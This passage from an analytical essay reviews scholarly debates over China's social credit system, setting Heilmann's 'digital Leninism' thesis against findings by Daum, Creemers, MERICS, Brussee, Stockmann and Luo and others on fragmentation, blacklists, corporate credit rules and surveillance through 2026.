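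He still had serious concerns about the national rules. The court's list could treat a person who refused to make a formal apology like a company that refused to clean up an environmental disaster. Joint punishment could let agencies add penalties that no law had set for the original offence. Some provincial criteria for blacklisting were "unnervingly vague". He was most worried by rules that required providers of online chat groups to give users credit levels and adjust their services accordingly. A provider could cut someone's access without any ruling by a court or agency, and had good reason to be overzealous because it might be liable for what users did. The legal scholars Cheung and Chen focus on similar problems in *From Datafication to Data State*. They argue that social credit evaluates people out of context and that a state able to monitor and rate its subjects so comprehensively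 leaves them little room to defend their autonomy.

In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, Daum (2021) pointed to two draft directories from the State Council's General Office, one listing the data officials could use and the other the punishments they could impose. Every item needed a legal basis, so he read the directories as evidence that social credit was mostly "a bureaucratic interface for existing legal and regulatory systems". MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* also ruled out a unified personal score. Requiring a legal basis restricts a provincial official who wants to punish job-hoppers, but it restricts the central leadership much less, because the leadership controls lawmaking.

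### Loubere, Reijers and the comparison with the West

In *The Global Age of Algorithm*, the China scholar Nicholas Loubere and a co-author objected instead that The Economist had presented something that was happening everywhere as peculiarly Chinese. They noted that only months before its articles on digital dictatorship, the magazine had praised lenders in poorer countries for assessing borrowers with psychological tests and personal data. Affirm, an American lender, had experimented with social media data to judge car buyers, and Lenddo, based in Hong Kong, told debtors' Facebook friends when they missed a payment.

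These examples show that intrusive scoring is not a Chinese invention. They compare less well with the court's list, because a borrower can usually look for another lender, but a defaulter has no alternative to the Supreme People's Court. Loubere and his co-author were less sceptical than Daum about where China was heading. They wrote that the planned national system would rate individuals using big data, and they imagined a small elite ruling local officials by algorithm, which is close to what Heilmann expected. To explain why the system was still so fragmented, they cited Heilmann's 2008 article on how Chinese local governments try out competing versions of a policy before the centre chooses among them.

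Wessel Reijers, then at the European University Institute in Florence, opened *A Dystopian Future?* (2019), a symposium he edited with Liav Orgad, with a philosophical case against scoring citizens. He defined a social credit system as one that tracks citizens' behaviour, scores them and rewards or punishes them accordingly. He argued that such a system destroys civic virtue, even though it might seem to encourage it. Following Aristotle, he held that a virtuous person acts well for its own sake, not for points. Following Hannah Arendt, he added that civic virtue means distinguishing oneself in public in unexpected ways, while a score can reward only conduct that officials have listed in advance. He also argued that people who must keep up their scores to live comfortably have less freedom to act politically.

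In *Untrustworthy*, his reply in the same symposium, Daum wrote that this definition came from neither Chinese law nor Chinese practice, and that China's system might not qualify as social credit under it. The factual criticism is fair, because Reijers writes that the Chinese government is giving each citizen a score and cites Creemers's 2018 paper in the same sentence, although Creemers had found no such national score. Reijers's argument still applies to places such as Rongcheng that awarded points for good citizenship. It has little to do with the court's list, because people who pay a debt so that they can fly again are not exercising civic virtue.

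Daum thought the mistake also did harm outside China, because people who judge every use of data against an imaginary Chinese extreme will see their own governments and companies as harmless. He also thought exaggeration distracts from worse abuses, such as those in Xinjiang, and may even help the Chinese government deter misconduct. CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, likewise warned that misrepresenting social credit distracts from the harm it really does.

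### Hoffman and the case for a design

The strongest case for seeing a single design behind the separate programmes came from Heilmann's own institute, MERICS, which published *Programming China* (Hoffman 2017) in December 2017. The paper traced the Party's interest in automated government back four decades. Chinese leaders had learned from scientists such as Qian Xuesen, who led the country's rocket programme, to think of society as a complex system that engineers could regulate through feedback. In 1995 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, called for the "informatization, automation and intelligent-ization of economic and social management". Jiang was pairing the economy with society, as Heilmann later did, more than twenty years before Heilmann coined "digital Leninism".

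Samantha Hoffman compared the Party's approach with "autonomic computing", IBM's name for computer systems that manage themselves, much as the nervous system regulates the body unconsciously. In her account, a new security commission under Xi coordinates the system, neighbourhood policing finds threats early, and emergency planning protects the system in a crisis. Social credit, she says, automates each citizen's "responsibility" to uphold Party rule, through convenience as well as fear. If she is right, the incompatible databases that Creemers described are not enough to determine whether there was a design.

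Hoffman gives better evidence of what China's leaders wanted than of how their system worked. Jiang's speech shows that they wanted automation long before they had the means. But the comparison with IBM's software is her own, and it is so loose that it fits many governments that collect information and respond to it. She also wrote that social credit rated people's comments on social media, whereas Creemers found that the government's system used only government-held data. She was cautious about what technology could do, calling these projects ongoing and arguing that the Party would still need propaganda and anti-corruption drives to keep its own members loyal.

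Creemers did not object to Hoffman's method. He praised her "diligent study of decades of government documents" in the MERICS interview and thanked her for help with his 2018 paper. Both could be largely right, because Hoffman was studying what the Party had wanted for forty years and Creemers was studying what its databases could do in 2018.

Creemers used the Leninist label himself and did not object to it. In *Cyber-Leninism*, he recalls that Mao wanted writers to be "spiritual engineers" who would create a new kind of progressive citizen. That lends some support to Heilmann's belief that the dream of a "New Human Being" lay behind social credit. Creemers differed from Heilmann mainly over whether the tools would work. In *Disrupting the Chinese state*, he argued that data might help Beijing overcome poor information and weak control over local government, but that the state's existing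 problems would probably reappear in digital form. His 2020 report found the least progress in the oversight of government administration, which is what a Leninist party would most want from digital tools. Local governments supplied most of the data, so central leaders who wanted to check on local officials had to rely largely on records those officials kept.

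## How the claims have held up since 2021

Heilmann thought that China's many programmes were growing together into one system and that the technology would work as a means of control. These claims need separate tests because neither depends on the other. A police force can have excellent cameras while the courts and the tax office keep incompatible files, and a government could merge all its files without changing how anyone behaves.

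### Social credit in pieces

MERICS, Heilmann's former institute, made the most detailed check of the first claim. It collected about 2,500 government documents for the 2021 study that ruled out a unified personal score, and examined 28 "model cities" that the government had chosen to test the national system. Its researchers counted 47 institutions involved in shaping social credit, some of them with conflicting aims. Only 10 to 25% of the records for various industry blacklists reached the central databases.

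Even in the model cities, which should have shown the system at its best, officials often worked with Excel spreadsheets or the messaging app WeChat, and some cities published their data as images. The authorities reported collecting 50 billion pieces of information nationwide, but the model cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. That is very little data to support the constantly updated personal record described in Heilmann's 2020 essay.

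The cities' points schemes resembled airline loyalty programmes. People joined voluntarily, and low scorers lost only minor perks. About 15% of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. Blacklists had much harsher consequences but affected few people. The 28 cities had listed just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to 0.5% of their population, and 70 to 90% of the listings were for defying a court judgment.

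MERICS also found that social credit covered government agencies but exempted the Party's own organisations. This suits a Leninist party, which accepts no outside oversight, but it means the system can do little to discipline the Party. However, SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes a 2019 scheme in a city of one million people that monitored and rewarded government employees more intensely than ordinary citizens. Heilmann had expected something like this, but most journalists who used his term had ignored that prediction.

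The same scheme supports most of Daum's argument about law, but not all of it. Of its 389 scoring rules, 265 punished bad behaviour. Existing laws and regulations already covered about two-thirds of the offences, and 83% of the most severe ones. With the remaining third, the local government punished moral and social conduct that the law did not cover, and officials could adapt the scoring to campaigns such as zero-Covid.

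A fragmented system can still be oppressive. MERICS reported that parents in Inner Mongolia who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum were threatened with blacklisting. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In a survey by a China Youth Daily research centre, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. Such fear could make people cautious, as Heilmann's panopticon requires, but people can't train themselves to obey a rule they don't know.

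MERICS called social credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Police projects such as Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang were far more invasive and often operated outside the law. Technology companies had a growing role in them, and cameras covered almost the whole country. This difference supports the critics' complaint that people confused social credit with police surveillance. Heilmann can fairly reply that his theory was never only about social credit. But the police projects had the same incompatible standards and patchy implementation as social credit, so they do not support his picture of a single system either.

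### The missing law and the newer rules

In November 2022, several central agencies published a draft law intended to give social credit a common legal basis. Daum, quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means*, said that the draft "doesn't reflect a major sea change at all". On his own website he called it a "Franken-law". 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* said that the drafters had put unification before clarification, and that the resulting jumble left many questions open. The legislature had placed the subject on its work plan in 2018, but NPC Observer's tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the bill as "not yet enacted" in January 2026.

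In his book *Social Credit* (2023), Vincent Brussee, who has also written on social credit for MERICS, explains the slow progress. The book's subtitle compares China's agencies to the Warring States, the rival kingdoms of ancient China. According to Marianne von Blomberg's review in The China Quarterly, Brussee argues that the central plan was so broad that each department could interpret it to suit itself, and that even departments that agreed often could not share data across the administrative hierarchy.

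Brussee also argues that China's practice of making policy through local experiments works badly for data systems, which need common formats from the start. One village can copy another's better way of allocating land, but if forty cities each build a database with its own definition of "credit", most of the databases have to be rebuilt before they can work together. This argument is awkward for Heilmann, who had used the same practice to explain China's rise.

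In a later essay for The China Story, *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, Brussee recalls that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, the officials replied, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?" At the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklisting to severe violations of law, and local governments cancelled or quietly abandoned most of their experiments over the next few years. Rongcheng made its scoring scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody there cared about collecting points any more. The Wire China (2023) judged that social credit had turned out "more dysfunctional than dystopian".

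The courts' list of judgment defaulters survived, with about nine million people on it. Brussee attributes its survival to a clear purpose and a single owner, the Supreme People's Court. The 2019 total of 14.5 million may include people who had already been removed, so the list has not necessarily shrunk.

Brussee thought the system "as we know it" might be dying, but the leadership has since put more effort into reviving it than he seems to have expected. In March 2025 China's State Council and the Party's Central Committee jointly issued a guideline of 23 measures for a social credit system with unified rules covering every type of entity. Experts cited by the State Council expected the measures to deal with fragmented rules and "data silos", which the original plan had tried to overcome eleven years earlier. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that there was still no comprehensive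 personal score, but also no better protection of citizens from state control.

The rules that followed mainly concern companies. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025) describes new measures on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing a company's negative records. The measures took effect on 1 April 2026. Days later, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported that the State Council's General Office wanted unified rules for evaluating companies, partly so that small firms could borrow more easily. MERICS subtitled its 2021 study "From fragmentation towards integration", and the rules for companies are becoming more integrated, as Heilmann's 2017 definition would suggest.

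One of the newer tools is also designed to make predictions, which Creemers found the government's system did not do in 2018. Regulators are building an index that estimates how likely a company is to break the rules and how much harm that would do. A careless drug factory would be rated a much higher risk than a careless classical music company. The rating determines how many random inspections a company gets but carries no formal punishment.

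Some of the trials use dubious evidence. Brussee found that authorities treat a young legal representative as riskier than an older one, and treat social media comments as a sign of risk even though a competitor can easily plant them. More inspections will also turn up more violations, which could prompt still more inspections, the kind of feedback loop that Farrell described in policing.

The use of AI in social credit for citizens remains more of a prospect. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (November 2026) described a study in which a Chinese legal scholar warned that adding AI to the system could greatly increase the government's ability to monitor and assess people. Heilmann had written in 2020 as if that had largely happened already.

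### Companies that can refuse

Heilmann's claim that companies must hand over unlimited data has held up less well than his claims about the Party's aims. The best evidence comes from *The Digital Dilemma*, the opening chapter of Stockmann and Luo's *Governing Digital China* (2025). They reject the usual "command and control" picture, in which technology companies simply carry out orders, and argue that it overestimates the Chinese state.

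They call their alternative "popular corporatism". The central government sets the direction, much like the chief executive of a large corporation, and can use force or money to get its way. But its officials lack the expertise to build popular digital services, so they depend on companies for technology, data and reach. The companies in turn depend on their users, who post less or move elsewhere if a platform censors too heavily or seems too ready to share personal data. That loses the company money and gives it a reason to resist the state, which sometimes allows this because it also wants economic growth.

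Stockmann and Luo used procurement notices to show this dependence. In these notices, state bodies named Tencent, Sina, Alibaba and Baidu as the only qualified bidders for certain services. They also interviewed 20 academics and product managers in 2015, 92 internet users in 2015 and 2016, and three current or former Alibaba employees in 2022. For their main survey, in 2018, they questioned 3,144 people face to face, with a response rate of 67.1%. They chose locations at random by GPS, which let them include migrant workers whom surveys based on household lists usually miss. They compared the answers with those from a similar 2008 survey of 3,989 people.

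They found that Alibaba and Tencent had resisted requests to share their credit data centrally, as Creemers had also reported, and that the two had received more lenient treatment than other companies.

The findings on users fit Heilmann's account better. People worried about privacy but still joined commercial credit schemes to get loans and other financial benefits, which is consistent with his claim that many Chinese people welcomed the convenience. People who knew credit rating mainly as a financial service thought the state was unlikely to use their data politically, and were more supportive of its involvement. Users who considered online discussion open and diverse also tended to trust the central government more. The researchers infer that partial freedom builds support for the regime, though people who already trust the government may also be less inclined to notice censorship.

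None of this looks much like the final stage of Heilmann's theory, in which people no longer notice the control. In the interview *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), Stockmann, one of the book's two authors, said that a very significant share of users took steps to protect their privacy and that some moved to less censored platforms.

The study has limits that matter for this dispute. Stockmann and Luo write that they could not see which data the platforms analysed or what leaders and companies said to each other. A company that refuses the central bank may still help the police. The 2018 survey excluded Xinjiang and Tibet, and it predated the pandemic and the regulatory campaign against technology companies that began in 2020. Stockmann told Hendrix that researchers can no longer run such surveys in China, so it will be difficult to find out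 whether the companies have lost their bargaining power.

The paper also counts Sesame Credit as part of social credit, because most Chinese people know the system through commercial ratings. MERICS treats it as separate because the government excluded technology companies' ratings from the official system. Both choices are defensible, but the finding that the state relies on Alibaba for credit ratings does not apply to the courts' blacklist, which does not require shopping data.

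Heilmann had also predicted that China could install its model in countries without a comparable party. Stockmann told Hendrix that she and Luo had found little evidence that any other country was implementing it, even though China promotes its software abroad. A government needs a great deal of money to be a worthwhile client for technology companies, and many can't afford it. But their book is about China, and they had looked only briefly at Vietnam and Singapore.

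### Surveillance at work

The pandemic is the best example of Chinese agencies overcoming their reluctance to share data. For *The big data bureau* (2026), Wen-Hsuan Tsai, Lin and Wang interviewed 14 officials in Hangzhou, Fuzhou, Wuxi and Quanzhou between September 2020 and January 2021. Most departments in these cities had previously kept their information to themselves, so an environmental bureau might fine a company while the market regulator was rating it excellent. The new big data bureaus, which reported to the mayor, required every department to upload its data to a main platform. Departments could then ask permission to download what they needed for a particular task, and had to upload any new data they collected.

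For its health code, Hangzhou used records from the three main telephone companies to check where residents had been over the previous 14 days. A green code let people enter public places, a yellow one meant seven days of quarantine at home and a red one meant 14. The government was promoting the system nationwide by August 2020.

Under the same arrangement, a Hangzhou website checked companies' eligibility for subsidies within minutes, where applications had once taken weeks or months. By July 2020 it had paid out 2.1 billion yuan from 152 schemes. This is one of the few documented cases of officials using pooled data to direct money to firms, so it supports the economic half of Heilmann's argument, although checking who qualifies for a subsidy is a much narrower task than planning an economy.

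Tsai, Lin and Wang conclude that data-sharing will strengthen the regime. Many of their interviewees worked for the bureaus involved and so had reason to describe data-sharing favourably. The four cities they studied are all in the prosperous east, and departments have fewer excuses for withholding data during an epidemic. The State Council's data-sharing rules of June 2025 suggest that the cooperation did not last.

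The chapter also says that cities blacklisted people whose social credit scores fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the MERICS study, which found that the central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. The chapter's own example is closer to MERICS's account. In February 2020, Wenzhou blacklisted 186 people for concealing symptoms or travel, or for refusing to cooperate with disease control, rather than for low scores, though it also deducted points from them. Some cities may still have used scores as the officials described, despite the central rules.

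Better evidence that surveillance can suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared government contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest across China and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. Because these areas had more unrest to begin with, comparing their protest numbers with those of other places would have been misleading, so the economists looked at weather conditions that make protests more likely. These conditions had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

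This result is the firmest support for Heilmann's second claim. It doesn't show how the technology reduced protests, because the contracts record what the police bought, not how they used it. The cameras may have identified organisers, or, as Strittmatter suspected, people may have stayed at home because they believed the cameras could. Fewer protests also don't mean people have come to share the Party's aims.

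Creemers has moved closer to Heilmann on the scale of those aims. In *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* (2025), Yu and Creemers wrote that no other government was as ambitious in automating its society. They describe a leadership that believes more data and computing power will yield scientifically optimal policies, and that hopes automation will reduce corruption by limiting local officials' discretion. Most of this fits Heilmann's account. Adam Knight's Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), also takes the Party's technological vision seriously but finds that it often clashed with what officials managed to implement.

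Creemers still doubts the results. He and Yu warn that studies which start from China's type of regime tend to overestimate central coordination, and that surveillance can be everywhere without amounting to total control. Much of the surveillance relies on "grid" staff, who each watch over a small neighbourhood and enter information by hand. Even the Xinjiang police platform combines automatically collected data with their entries. Yu and Creemers cite research showing that these workers are often too busy with data entry to go out on the streets, and that some falsify records to meet targets or deceive their superiors.

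Local officials can also use a working system for their own purposes. In Henan province, officials manipulated certain people's health codes to stop them from gathering to protest. The technology did what those officials wanted, which supports Heilmann's view of its power. The officials responsible received demotions or demerits under Party rules instead of being prosecuted. Heilmann had predicted that AI might eventually make the Party's human organisation unnecessary, but in Henan the leadership had to use that organisation to discipline the people who controlled the technology.
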